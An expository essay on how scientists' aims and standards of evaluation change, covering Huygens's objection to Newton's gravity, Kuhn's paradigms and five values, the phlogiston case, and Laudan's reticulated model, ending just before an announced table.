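# Changing aims and standards of evaluation in the history of science

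## Aims, values, rules and theories

Scientists judge a theory by whether it fits the measurements, is simple, makes its subject intelligible and predicts correctly. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science treated these standards as fixed and the history of science as a history of theories. Since the 1960s, many have held that the standards change too. They still disagree about how deep the changes go and whether scientists' new aims led to their discoveries or resulted from them.

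In the *Principia* of 1687, Isaac Newton argued that all bodies attract one another with a force that weakens as the square of the distance between them, but he did not explain how the force gets from one body to the other. Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician and physicist and one of the book's ablest readers, thought this reason enough to reject the theory. He begins his *Discourse on the Cause of Gravity* of 1690 (in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXI. Cosmologie*, 1944) by requiring that anyone who wants an intelligible cause of gravity assume only bodies made of the same matter, which differ in size, shape and motion and have no inclination of their own to approach each other. An attraction built into matter fails that condition whatever the measurements show. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton’s Argument for Universal Gravitation*, cites a letter of the same year to the philosopher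 Leibniz in which Huygens called the notion absurd.

Some 270 years later the American physicist Richard Feynman taught the same law to undergraduates and pointed to the same gap. According to *Gravity* (2025), a short commentary on his lecture, he treated the gap as normal for physics, since the conservation of energy also lets people calculate without describing any machinery. He went through one mechanism others had proposed, in which fast particles strike the Earth from every side except where the Sun blocks them, and so push it toward the Sun. This mechanism reproduces the inverse-square law but fails elsewhere, and Feynman kept the law without it.

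Huygens and Feynman both cared about numbers, but they differed over whether accurate numbers are enough without a mechanism. Nauenberg (2015) quotes Huygens's pleasure at Newton's calculation of how strong gravity would feel to inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn. Ducheyne shows that Huygens even accepted a force that draws the planets toward the Sun, because he could imagine some moving matter that produced it. But he rejected the idea that bodies attract one another across empty space.

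### Five terms

A theory is a body of claims about the world, such as Newton's claim that all bodies attract one another according to a certain law. An aim is what people want inquiry to achieve, such as truth, certain knowledge, explanation or reliable prediction. Huygens wanted gravity explained by causes he could understand. A physicist who accepts the law for its predictions may also hope for such an explanation, but would be satisfied with reliable prediction.

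An epistemic value is a feature that counts in a theory's favour as knowledge. Accuracy is an epistemic value that both Newton and Huygens prized. Huygens also required mechanical intelligibility, meaning that natural effects must be explainable by the size, shape, motion and contact of bodies. A methodological rule is an instruction for conducting or judging inquiry, such as "assume nothing but size, shape and motion". Newton answered his critics with a contrary rule in the second edition of the *Principia*, that anything not deduced from the phenomena is a hypothesis and hypotheses have no place in experimental philosophy (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*). The term "standard" covers both values and rules.

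Scientists' aims are harder to identify than their standards, because different aims can support the same standard. Someone who wants truth values accuracy as a sign of it, while someone who wants prediction values accuracy for its own sake. The two could agree about nearly every theory, so we can seldom tell what scientists were aiming for just from which theories they preferred.

### What "the standards changed" can mean

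The phrase covers at least five different events.

1. Scientists adopt a new ultimate aim. People who had wanted certain knowledge of nature settle for conclusions that later evidence may correct. Newton's fourth rule of reasoning, which he added in the third edition, fits the more modest aim: he asks readers to hold a conclusion drawn from phenomena as true, or very nearly true, until other phenomena sharpen it or turn up exceptions.
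2. A new value joins the list. A field that had judged theories by their fit to known observations starts to give separate credit for correct predictions of things nobody yet knew. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, made such novel predictions his measure of how fast knowledge grows.
3. The values stay and their weights shift. In a draft on the way to the *Principia*, Newton wrote that a planet traces a fresh orbit each time round, because all the planets act on one another. An astronomer who used to prefer one neat ellipse, and now takes those tangled paths because they match the sky better, still values simplicity but lets accuracy outrank it.
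4. The word for a value stays and its meaning shifts. For Huygens an intelligible theory had to work by size, shape and motion. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whose proposal Ducheyne examines, call a theory intelligible to scientists who can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Huygens himself could do that with Newton's theory, so it was intelligible to him in their sense and absurd in his own.
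5. Scientists adopt a new rule for an old aim. Doctors have long wanted to know which treatments work. The instruction to keep patients and experimenters from knowing who received the drug is a newer means to that end.

The demand for a mechanism lost its force somewhere between Huygens and Feynman, which could reflect any of the five kinds of change, or several together. Physicists may have stopped wanting explanations and started wanting predictions. They may have changed the list, the weights, or what they were willing to call intelligible. Or they may still want exactly what Huygens wanted, but follow a rule against guessing at mechanisms too early. The difference matters because adopting a better rule for an old aim is ordinary learning, in which people compare the two rules and see which gets them more of what they want. If their ultimate aim changes, they have no such comparison, or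 at least no obvious one, because what they want has itself changed.

### The older view

Before the 1960s, the leading philosophers of science allowed for new theories but much less for new standards for judging them. The logical empiricists, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and included Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach, tried to work out how evidence supports a hypothesis. Karl Popper rejected the idea that evidence supports hypotheses. He wanted scientists to put bold hypotheses to severe tests and drop the ones that failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on historicism, both camps thought scientific rationality consisted in deciding correctly about a theory once the hypotheses and data were given. On its account, both also took the data to be independent of theory, and the goals and standards to be logically independent of it. Einstein's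 theory could therefore replace Newton's without changing the logic used to judge between them.

Keeping theory and standards apart made sense because, if accepting a theory also means accepting standards that favour it, its success by those standards proves very little. Huygens's condition, "Assume only size, shape and motion", is open to this complaint. It is an instruction, but it rests on a theory about what matter is, so a rival theory of matter was bound to fail it.

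The older view varied among its proponents. Popper regarded the aims of science as conventions that people decide on. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this leaves them arbitrary, because scientists could then use reason to work out how to reach a goal but not to judge whether the goal is worth having. Carnap and Reichenbach distinguished change within a framework from a change of framework, which brings them closer to their later critics than their reputation suggests.

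These critics used history to challenge the idea that science follows a fixed logic. *Scientific Change*, a 1963 volume of case studies by historians of science, opened with questions from its editor, including one about "new criteria of satisfactory explanation replacing the old" (reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*). Thomas Kuhn and others went further and argued that the fixed logic did not describe what good scientists had actually done. If they were right, either much of the best science was irrational or philosophers had the wrong account of rationality. Most philosophers today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accept that the historical evidence told against the old accounts, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

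### Discovering, pursuing and accepting

Standards also serve different purposes at different stages. Discovering a theory means arriving at it, pursuing it means judging it worth working on, and accepting it means treating it as established. The older philosophers left discovery out of their logic and concentrated on acceptance, so pursuit had no clear place.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, and pursue the line of research that is now solving them fastest. Suppose an old tradition has solved a hundred equally important problems, one of them in the last ten years, and a young rival has solved ten, eight of them in the same period. Laudan's advice is to accept the old one for now and work on the new one. These numbers are invented, and critics pressed him on this point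 because nobody has a reliable way to count or weigh problems. His formula has lasted less well than his distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which nearly everyone in the field now uses in some version.

Newton's theory spent decades at the middle stage. He sent the astronomer Edmond Halley a nine-page tract on orbits in 1684 and published the full theory three years later. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the *Principia*, in the first half of the eighteenth century anyone could have shown at most that the theory had great promise. The worst unresolved problem was that the long axis of the Moon's orbit slowly turns, and the theory seemed to yield only about half the observed rate. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut resolved this discrepancy some two decades after Newton's death, and other results came in around the same time.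 By the 1790s, researchers on orbits and on the shape of the Earth treated the theory as established.

In 1720, a careful astronomer could reasonably have worked on Newton's theory of gravity without believing it, so evidence about aims is easy to misread. People who calculated with a force that had no known mechanism may still have wanted one, and only thought the calculations worth doing. Working on a theory and accepting it do affect each other, though. Huygens and Leibniz objected to accepting a force without a contact mechanism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, their opposition delayed the theory's influence on the Continent.

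### Three rival claims

There are three views of how scientists' aims relate to major discoveries. The first is that new aims had to come before the discoveries and made them possible. The second is that new aims followed the discoveries, as scientists saw what their methods could achieve and came to want more of it. The third is that scientists have always wanted roughly the same things from inquiry, and their methods of getting them improved.

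Each has some support in Newton's case alone. In the preface to the first edition of the Principia, he proposed to look for the forces of nature behind observed motions, and he was willing to leave their mechanism open. That aim came before the theory's success and perhaps helped to produce it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it became the main pursuit of physics as a whole only because the theory succeeded. In manuscripts of about 1712, which Ducheyne transcribes, Newton described natural philosophy as an argument from phenomena to their causes, then to the causes of those causes, and so on to a first cause. On that evidence, he put off the question of what causes gravity but never stopped wanting to answer it.

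In Kuhn's account, scientific revolutions change goals and theories together. This fits the claim that new aims make new theories possible, but does not prove that the aims came first. Laudan held that new knowledge can make it reasonable to adopt a new goal. John Worrall, a follower of Lakatos, defended a fixed methodology against Laudan, while granting that nobody can establish one by pure reasoning. De Regt and Dieks say that scientists share the same general aims but differ over how to achieve them.

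Whether these claims conflict depends on whose aim is meant and at which stage it is supposed to have mattered. One person may change aims long before a profession does, and an aim may help someone find a theory without playing any part in its acceptance. An aim that nobody expressed until after a discovery is unlikely to have caused it. It is harder to establish whether someone with the old aims could have done the same work. Huygens is good evidence on part of this question. He still demanded a mechanism, but he followed Newton's mathematics and, as Ducheyne describes, devised an experiment to decide between Newton's theory and his own. The old aim therefore did not stop him from understanding or testing the new theory. He did not discover it, though, and his case does not show whether the old aim would have prevented him from doing so.

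If new aims made the great discoveries possible, an AI system that must keep the goal its designers gave it may be unable to make discoveries of that kind. People would then have to weigh those discoveries against the risk of letting the system change its own goals. If the aims changed only after the discoveries, or never changed, a system with a fixed goal could make such discoveries while people still choose its goals.

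## Kuhn: how a scientific revolution changes the standards

Thomas Kuhn trained as a physicist at Harvard before moving into the history of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Aristotle's physics bewildered him until he found, rather suddenly, that he could follow it without judging it by later science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a revolution replaces some of a field's standards along with its theory, so the two sides disagree partly about the standards themselves.

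### From puzzles to revolutions

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in two senses. In the narrow sense it means a piece of research that a whole field admires and copies, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions. In the wide sense it means everything the members of the field share as a result: theories, instruments, techniques and values. Students learn the wide paradigm by working through the narrow one. They pick up theory, methods and standards together, and usually can't separate them afterwards.

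Kuhn called most work in a mature field "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. Like someone doing a crossword, researchers in normal science assume that their problem has an answer and that finding it depends mostly on their own skill. Their paradigm gives them a supply of puzzles, a way to approach them and a model of what a good solution looks like.

Some puzzles resist solution, and Kuhn called these anomalies. Popper held that one reproducible result against a theory was enough to reject it, but Kuhn thought that scientists usually ignore such a result or explain it away. He thought they were right to, since research would stall if they abandoned their framework at each difficulty. An anomaly becomes serious when it disrupts ordinary work, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that everyone uses. If enough of this trouble builds up, the field loses confidence in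 its paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. Scientists then start to propose rivals, and only then they test the paradigm itself, by comparing it with a rival.

The comparison is difficult because a new paradigm often changes which problems scientists try to solve. Those who adopt it may hand some old problems to another science or stop regarding them as scientific, and may come to treat a question that once looked trivial as the model of a great achievement. Every paradigm leaves some of its own problems unsolved, and these differ from one paradigm to another. The two sides therefore argue about which problems it is more important to have solved, and each bases its answer on the problems its own paradigm recognizes.

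Kuhn accepted that such arguments are circular, but he thought they could still be very persuasive, since people who argue from inside a new paradigm can show others what research would be like if they joined. In his view, the arguments cannot compel anyone who doesn't accept their starting point. He compared the situation to a political revolution, in which the parties recognise no institution above them both. He wrote that in the choice of a paradigm there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". He called the old and new traditions incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure.

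Kuhn qualified these claims more than his reputation suggests. He called the arguments between rival schools "partially circular" and their disagreement over problems and solutions incomplete. The schools therefore share some common ground, and much of the later dispute about Kuhn concerns how much.

### Phlogiston and the metals

Kuhn's clearest example of a changed standard comes from chemistry. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists held that anything that burns contains phlogiston, an ingredient it gives off as it burns. They thought a metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earth, roughly what we would call its ore. In their view, heating the ore with charcoal produced a metal because the charcoal supplied the phlogiston.

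Explaining the qualities of substances was one of the recognised tasks of chemistry, and the phlogiston theory did this for metals and their ores. Red iron ore and green copper ore look nothing alike, yet iron and copper both shine and flatten under a hammer. According to phlogiston chemists, the ores differ because they contain different earths, and the metals share these properties because they all contain phlogiston. The theory also explained why burning sulphur or carbon yields acids, and why a flame in a closed vessel reduces the volume of the air.

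The phlogiston theory did badly at explaining changes in weight. A metal that burns should lose phlogiston and so, presumably, become lighter, but it becomes heavier. In modern figures, 100 grams of copper turn into about 125 grams of black copper oxide. Antoine Lavoisier attributed the extra weight to something the metal takes up from the air, which he named oxygen. He and later John Dalton built a chemistry around the weights and proportions in which substances combine.

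Lavoisier treated metals as separate elements with no shared ingredient, so he could not explain why they resemble one another. Kuhn claims that chemists made up for this loss by changing their standards. For much of the nineteenth century, they did not fault a chemical theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Doppelt (2006), in *Scientific Revolutions*, points out that chemists could still formulate the old questions but no longer treated the lack of an answer as a defect.

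Twentieth-century chemists reversed the change and, with the help of quantum mechanics, went back to explaining the colours and other qualities of substances, with great success. They now trace the shine of metals to electrons that move freely through all of them, so metals do share a common ingredient. Kuhn used the reversal to argue that standards don't steadily improve. In his view, the nineteenth-century chemists changed their standards as the new paradigm required, without raising or lowering them.

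It is less clear that the new standard helped Lavoisier win. Kuhn later wrote that phlogiston chemists had "scarcely attempted" to account for weight relations. If so, Lavoisier's supporters were applying a standard that those chemists had never adopted. But Doppelt says that phlogiston chemists tried seriously to explain the gain in weight and failed. If they did, weight was already a problem by their own standards, and Lavoisier solved it. Chemists could then have been impressed by his theory without a new standard. On this reading, the standards changed after the discovery, and chemists needed the change only to stop worrying about what they gave up by accepting his theory.

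### Kuhn loss and persuasion

Philosophers now call this a Kuhn loss, which occurs when an old theory solved a problem that its successor doesn't solve or that scientists no longer consider a problem. Usage varies slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the term to lost explanations, while Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* applies it to the beliefs that scientists discard. The metals example fits both uses, because chemists gave up both the belief in phlogiston and the explanation of the metals' resemblance that depended on it.

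Kuhn set a limit on such losses. In 1970 he wrote that a new theory has to keep nearly all of the old theory's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some power to explain qualities. He also thought that a revolution increases the total number and importance of solved problems. These views are hard to reconcile with the claim that no standard stands above the two paradigms. If scientists in every revolution give up qualitative explanations more readily than numerical results, then they share at least one standard that survives the revolution.

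Patton asks how anyone can persuade a sceptic when the two sides count gains and losses differently. She reads Kuhn as holding that evidence alone won't persuade them. A paradigm includes ways of seeing and handling phenomena, which scientists don't test the way they test a prediction. She imagines a scientist who was taught that electricity is always a fluid and so has trouble recognising a dry cell as a source of electricity. Before they can weigh evidence about batteries, they have to change several connected beliefs about what electricity is and how to generate it.

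Patton's other example comes from Kuhn. When Einstein proposed that space is curved, some laypeople laughed. Kuhn thought they were not simply wrong, since by "space" they meant something flat that matter does not affect, and Newton's physics needed space to be like that. Patton says just telling these people that space is curved would be useless. She would ask them to set aside their meaning of "space" for a moment, suppose that matter can bend it, and see whether this gives them a simpler approach to gravity and solves problems that Newton's theory handled badly.

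This is a plausible account of how people come to understand a strange theory. But the last step in Patton's approach appeals to simplicity and solved problems, which the sceptic presumably valued all along. So she shows that sceptics may need to see things differently before they can appreciate the reasons for a theory, which is a weaker claim than that those reasons count for only one side. Patton also denies that relativity won by accounting for more facts than Newton's theory. On Doppelt's account, which is less favourable to Kuhn, Einstein explained gravity without losing any of the data or problems that the Newtonians had handled. If a new theory keeps all of these and adds to them, the two sides have much less reason to talk past each other.

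Kuhn expected that some people would never accept the new approach. On Patton's reading, younger scientists are more willing to switch because they have invested less in the old one. Kuhn also mentioned that the nationality or personality of the leading figures may play a part. Some sociologists later argued that social and political factors always decide the outcome, but Kuhn rejected this. He thought the decisive considerations almost always came from within science, mainly from how well each side solved puzzles.

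### The five values

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing the choice of theories to mob psychology. He replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that they had misunderstood him completely, and he listed five features of a good theory that scientists on both sides of a revolution care about:

- **Accuracy:** what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. Kuhn included agreement about qualities as well as numbers.
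- **Consistency:** the theory contradicts neither itself nor the other accepted theories that bear on its subject.
- **Scope:** it applies well beyond the facts that its authors designed it to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads researchers to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

Kuhn called values such as accuracy, scope and fruitfulness the shared basis for choosing between theories, and he was willing to regard them as "permanent attributes of science". McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, finds this ironic, because Laudan, who had accused Kuhn of subjectivism, held that no such values are permanent. But Kuhn thought the values were permanent only if the list is short and nobody specifies them too exactly. Their meaning in practice and their weight vary with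 the period, the field and the person. So the values may last partly because they are vague, and two scientists who share them may still choose different theories.

Sixteenth-century astronomy illustrates both problems. Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planetary system, where Ptolemy had put the Earth. The two systems were about equally accurate until Johannes Kepler revised the Copernican one, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the accepted physics, which required a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and clouds drift. Whether the Copernican system was simpler depended on what people meant by simplicity. Computing where Mars would be next month took about as much work with either system. Explaining only the general pattern, such as why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, took one circle per planet with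 Copernicus and two with Ptolemy. Kepler and Galileo cared about simplicity in the second sense, but Kuhn thought the first was more natural to working astronomers.

Accuracy has the same ambiguity in chemistry. The oxygen theory accurately explained weights, while the phlogiston theory accurately explained why metals are alike. To say which was more accurate overall, a chemist had to decide which area mattered more. Kuhn thought that competent chemists could disagree about this without violating any of the five values.

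### A worked example

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that two chemists, Anna and Ben, give an old and a new theory marks out of ten on each value, and that they agree on every mark. Each then multiplies the marks by weights that express how much the values matter, and adds up the results:

S = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + (w₃ × s₃) + (w₄ × s₄) + (w₅ × s₅)

Here s is a theory's score on a value and w is the weight of that value. The numbers below are invented, and both sets of weights add up to 20.

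| Value | Old theory | New theory | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Consistency | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Scope | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Simplicity | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Fruitfulness | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

For Anna, the old theory gets 50 + 36 + 21 + 12 + 4 = 123 and the new one gets 80 + 20 + 15 + 12 + 7 = 134, so she prefers the new theory. For Ben, the old theory gets 30 + 45 + 28 + 18 + 8 = 129 and the new one gets 48 + 25 + 20 + 18 + 14 = 125, so he prefers the old one. They agree about the evidence, hold the same five values, and rank them in the same order, but Ben cares less about accuracy, relative to the other values, than Anna does.

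Interpreting one value differently can have the same effect. Suppose someone convinces Ben that simplicity means needing few basic assumptions, so he raises the new theory's simplicity score from 6 to 8. The theory's total rises by 6 to 131, and Ben switches to it without changing his weights.

Kuhn never proposed such a formula, and he denied that scientists follow any procedure that would settle the choice for everyone. The formula also assumes that scientists can put simplicity and accuracy on numerical scales and trade one against the other, which is doubtful. But it illustrates his point that people can share their values, reason correctly and still disagree. If the new theory had scored at least as well as the old one on every value and better on some, any set of positive weights would have favored it. The disagreements Kuhn describes can therefore arise only while each theory is better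 on at least one value, and they may end when one theory catches up where it was behind. Copernican astronomy caught up in accuracy once Kepler had revised it.

### Do scientists weigh the values differently?

Kuhn argued from historical cases, whereas Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural and social scientists about which virtues they prefer in a theory and compared their answers with those of philosophers. All three groups ranked the virtues in very similar orders. Schindler concluded that theory choice is much more determinate than some have suggested.

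Social scientists in particular tended to regard simplicity as an epistemic value, while philosophers did not. All three groups preferred a theory with fewer or simpler principles to one that assumes fewer kinds of thing.

This counts against the idea that each field has its own scale of values. It counts less against Kuhn's main claim, because people can rank values in the same order but weight them differently, as Anna and Ben do when they choose opposite theories. Groups can also give similar answers even when their members differ, and people who rank "accuracy" first in a questionnaire may still disagree over whether accuracy about the weights of substances matters more than accuracy about the resemblance of metals. And a survey of people working today can't show whether chemists in 1780 would have given the same order.

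### Do new weights mean new aims?

Different aims can support the same values, so we can't tell from the sum what Anna and Ben are trying to achieve. Their weights may differ because they have different aims, or because they share an aim and one of them is mistaken about how to achieve it.

McMullin offers a way to tell these cases apart. He treats predictive accuracy and explanatory power as goals of science, wanted for their own sake. Consistency, fruitfulness and the absence of arbitrary patches are means, which scientists trust because theories that have them tend to predict and explain well. On this view, scientists have learned something about means when they give more weight to fruitfulness because fruitful theories have turned out well. Giving up explanation for the sake of prediction is closer to a change of aims.

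McMullin also thinks that few revolutions change the goals of science. Kuhn counted the discovery of X-rays as a revolution because it upset the way physicists used cathode-ray equipment, but nobody had to change their mind about what a good theory is. McMullin calls such a revolution shallow. He places the chemical revolution in the middle, since Lavoisier and Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston, seem to have judged theories by the same kinds of criteria, though perhaps with different weights. The revolution he calls deep ran from Copernicus to Newton and changed people's idea of what counts as evidence about nature. He suspects that science may have needed only one revolution of that kind.

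Doppelt defends a stronger reading of Kuhn. He agrees that chemists before and after Lavoisier both valued explanations that unify many phenomena. But they disagreed about which phenomena needed explaining, and Doppelt counts this as a difference in standards. Each side could give the other good reasons, but the strength of those reasons depended on the standard used to judge them. He concludes that, at the time of a revolution, it may be no more rational to accept the new paradigm than to keep the old one, a position he calls moderate relativism. He allows that this could be true of chemists in the 1780s even though chemistry made clear progress over the next two centuries.

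Doppelt is right that appealing to "explanation" settles nothing until people agree about what needs explaining. But McMullin's distinction still matters for the question of aims. Chemists who stopped demanding an explanation of why metals are alike may have stopped wanting one, or they may have judged that the problem was too hard for now and that studying weights was more promising. In the second case, they changed their view of what was worth working on but still aimed to explain the properties of matter. Chemists took up the old question again when they had the tools, which suggests that the interest had survived, although it may have died out and been revived by later chemists. Kuhn's evidence therefore shows that a standard changed, but not that anyone's ultimate aim did.

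Some philosophers would not separate the virtues from the aim of theorising. *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* argues that the virtues themselves make up that aim. If that is right, someone who reweighs the virtues also changes the aim to some degree. This view makes it harder to ask whether the new weights are an improvement, because there is no further goal to test them against.

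Kuhn had a similar difficulty, because he gave up the most obvious further goal, describing what is really there. In the 1970 postscript to his book, he wrote that when values conflict, most scientists choose by puzzle-solving ability, and that later theories solve puzzles better than earlier ones. But he denied that later theories come closer to describing what is really there, and he doubted that the idea even makes sense. As McMullin puts it, Kuhn kept the good reasons for choosing a theory but gave up the claim that the chosen theory is likely to be true.

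McMullin thinks that this combination fails on one of Kuhn's own cases. Venus and Mercury never stray far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy could reproduce this only by stipulating that the centres of their smaller circles always lie on the line from the Earth to the Sun. In Copernicus's system, it follows because both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. Kuhn described the appeal of the Copernican system to early converts as aesthetic. McMullin replies that Copernicus gave a cause for something Ptolemy had merely assumed, and that a theory that does this for several facts at once is more likely to be true. The two systems predicted about equally well, so if astronomers had wanted only correct predictions, it would be hard to see why they counted this causal explanation in Copernicus's favour.

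This seems a fair description of what Copernicus and Kepler were after. It does not prove that they were right to treat causal explanations as a sign of truth, and Kuhn could answer that they were looking for a better instrument for solving puzzles and found one. But he would still need to explain why scientists should trust these five values rather than others. Howard Sankey raises this problem in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, arguing that Kuhn's values have no grounding as means to knowledge and so give science only a minimal kind of objectivity. Sankey would ground them by treating methodological rules as reliable ways of reaching the truth, but he concedes that scientists still need judgement to decide how much each rule matters in a given case. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists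 choose their criteria freely and can agree to disagree.

Kuhn did not think the choice was free. He held that scientists learn their values partly from experience and adjust them as theories change. In a passage that McMullin quotes, he called this adjustment "a belated and largely unconscious concomitant of theory choice". In 1962 he had described theory and standards as arriving together. By 1977 he thought that standards usually change after theories do, and change less. He needed this to be true because, he wrote, if scientists replaced their values as fast as their theories, neither could justify the other. His later position is closer to the view that new standards result from discoveries than to the view that they make discoveries possible.

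Kuhn left open how a change of theory changes scientists' values, and when they are right to let it do so. McMullin objects that without an answer, nobody can tell how much those values could change before theory choice stopped being rational.

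## Laudan's reticulated model: how theories, methods and aims correct one another

In *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan tried to explain when scientists are right to let a new theory change their standards. He started from the fact that scientists often disagree, sometimes for decades, yet usually end up agreeing. Earlier philosophers had found it hard to explain both the disagreement and the agreement.

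The logical empiricists and Popper could explain why scientists agree. If all scientists apply the same rules to the same evidence, they should reach the same answer. But this makes long disagreements between competent scientists puzzling. Kuhn and other critics had the opposite problem. *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (Sankey 1996) describes Laudan's view that these critics gave scientists so many grounds for disagreement that no argument seemed able to end it. Laudan thought both camps went wrong by accepting the same picture of how scientists justify their choices, which he called the hierarchical model.

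### The hierarchical model

The model has three levels. Theories and other factual claims are at the bottom, methodological rules are in the middle, and aims are at the top. People settle a dispute at one level by appealing to something they share at the level above.

Suppose two weather forecasters disagree about whether a dry spring will lead to a dry summer. If both follow the rule "find the past years most like this one and expect the same to happen again", they can settle the matter by looking up the records. Now suppose only one follows this rule, while the other calculates forward from today's temperatures, pressures and winds. They disagree about a rule, but if both want accurate forecasts, they can choose the rule that serves this aim better. Finally, suppose one wants accurate forecasts and the other wants to understand why the weather changes. The model gives them no way to settle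 this dispute, because it contains nothing above aims that they could appeal to.

According to Lugg (1986), in *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?*, philosophers who accepted the model dealt with this gap in two ways. Some assumed that all scientists share the same aims, and others held that reasoning cannot settle disputes about aims. Laudan placed Reichenbach in the second group. Cíntora (1999) reports in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* that Reichenbach thought people select the aims of science by "volitional decisions".

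Laudan also thought that the hierarchical model overstated how reliably shared rules settle disputes about theories and shared aims settle disputes about rules. Two theories may both satisfy the rules, and two different rules may serve the same aim equally well. Scientists can therefore disagree about a theory even when they share all their rules and aims, although Laudan considered this unusual.

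The forecasters' second dispute also shows that reasoning can go up the hierarchy as well as down. To find out which rule gives more accurate forecasts, they have to check how each rule has performed or learn how the atmosphere behaves. Either way, they use facts, from the bottom level, to choose between rules. Laudan saw no reason why people couldn't use facts to criticise aims as well.

### A net instead of a ladder

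"Reticulated" means arranged like a net. In Laudan's reticulated model, scientists can use theories, methods and aims to correct one another, and no level is more basic than the others. The forecasters can illustrate each link:

- They use methods to justify theories. They accept a theory of storms because it has passed the tests that their rules prescribe.
- They use theories to judge whether a method works. If they discover that storms grow out of differences too small to measure, they have reason to distrust a method that relies on rough resemblances between years.
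- They use aims to justify methods. Matching this year with past years is worth the trouble only if it gives them something they want.
- They use methods to judge whether they can pursue an aim. If no way of measuring or calculating brings them any closer to it, they have reason to reconsider.
- They use theories to judge which aims are attainable. They also expect the theories they accept to have the qualities they say they want.

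Lugg objects that these links differ in kind. An aim can justify a method. Wanting accurate forecasts, for example, is a reason to use the method that produces them. A theory, however, only limits the choice of aims. A forecaster could easily count the clouds every morning, but that gives her no reason to do it. Lugg concludes that Laudan improved the hierarchical model without replacing it.

Lugg seems right about the difference, but Laudan needed only the weaker link to show that aims are open to criticism. If people can have factual reasons for dropping an aim, some disputes about aims are more than differences in taste.

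Lugg also doubts that scientists argue by moving from one level to another. In his view, they usually attack the weak points of a rival position, borrow its strong points and revise their own views until the two sides no longer disagree. He notes that Laudan's own historical examples fit this pattern. The reticulated model may therefore describe the reasons available to scientists better than it describes the order in which they raise them.

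### Two tests for an aim

Laudan's first test of an aim is whether people have any grounds for believing they can reach it. He called aims that fail this test utopian and described three ways of failing.

Logic or the laws of nature may make an aim impossible to reach. Laudan's example is infallible knowledge. A law of nature covers all cases, but people can check only some of them, so they can never rule out an exception. Iranzo (1995), in *Epistemic Values in Science*, adds that infallible knowledge may have been a goal of science for long periods, but nearly everyone now accepts that scientific knowledge is open to revision.

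An aim may also be too vague to state. Laudan thought this was true of simplicity and elegance, because most people who praise them cannot say what they are. Iranzo thinks this is fair to elegance but not to simplicity, which has several fairly clear meanings that he would test separately. Like McMullin, he separates goals from the means to them. He also objects that Laudan used "aim", "goal" and "value" as if they meant the same thing.

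People may also be able to state an aim clearly but have no way of recognising when they have reached it. Laudan's example is truth. Someone can explain what it would mean for a theory of atoms to be true but be unable to tell whether it is true, or even getting closer to the truth. Laudan concluded that scientists should not aim at true theories.

Many philosophers reject this conclusion. Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least roughly true, argue that it would be very strange if there were no atoms and the world behaved exactly as if there were. Laudan agreed that a true theory would be successful but denied that success shows a theory to be true. He pointed to successful theories that scientists later gave up.

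Cíntora finds the test unclear. If recognising truth requires an infallible sign of it, truth fails the test, but so does reliable prediction, since nobody has an infallible sign that a theory will go on predicting correctly. If fallible signs are enough, scientists have some for truth, since a failed prediction is a sign that something in the theory is false. This considerably weakens Laudan's case against truth as an aim, and leaves open the possibility that scientists have wanted truth all along and had no reason to stop.

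Laudan's second test is whether an aim agrees with the aims implicit in the theories its holder accepts. Suppose a forecaster says she wants only accurate forecasts but keeps rejecting a very accurate formula because nobody can explain why it works. Her choices suggest she also wants explanations. Laudan's main historical case is the dispute over the eighteenth-century ethers, invisible fluids that scientists used in their explanations even though the official view of science was that they should keep to what they could observe.

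Failing the second test is less serious than failing the first. According to Iranzo, an unattainable aim must be abandoned at once, whereas a conflict only shows that something is wrong. The forecaster could admit that she wants explanations, or she could keep her stated aim and start using the formula. Laudan accepted that people can resolve such a conflict in either way. Iranzo therefore suspects that the second test may be useful for little more than approving changes of aim that scientists have already made.

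### From one tradition to another in three steps

Laudan thought Kuhn was wrong to treat a paradigm as something scientists accept or reject as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a dramatic change in one place seldom or never upsets everything else. Scientists can then use the parts that stay the same to judge the part that changes.

In Laudan's scheme, a community starts out accepting theory 1, method 1 and aim 1, and ends up accepting theory 2, method 2 and aim 2. The table illustrates this with an invented and much simplified history of weather forecasting.

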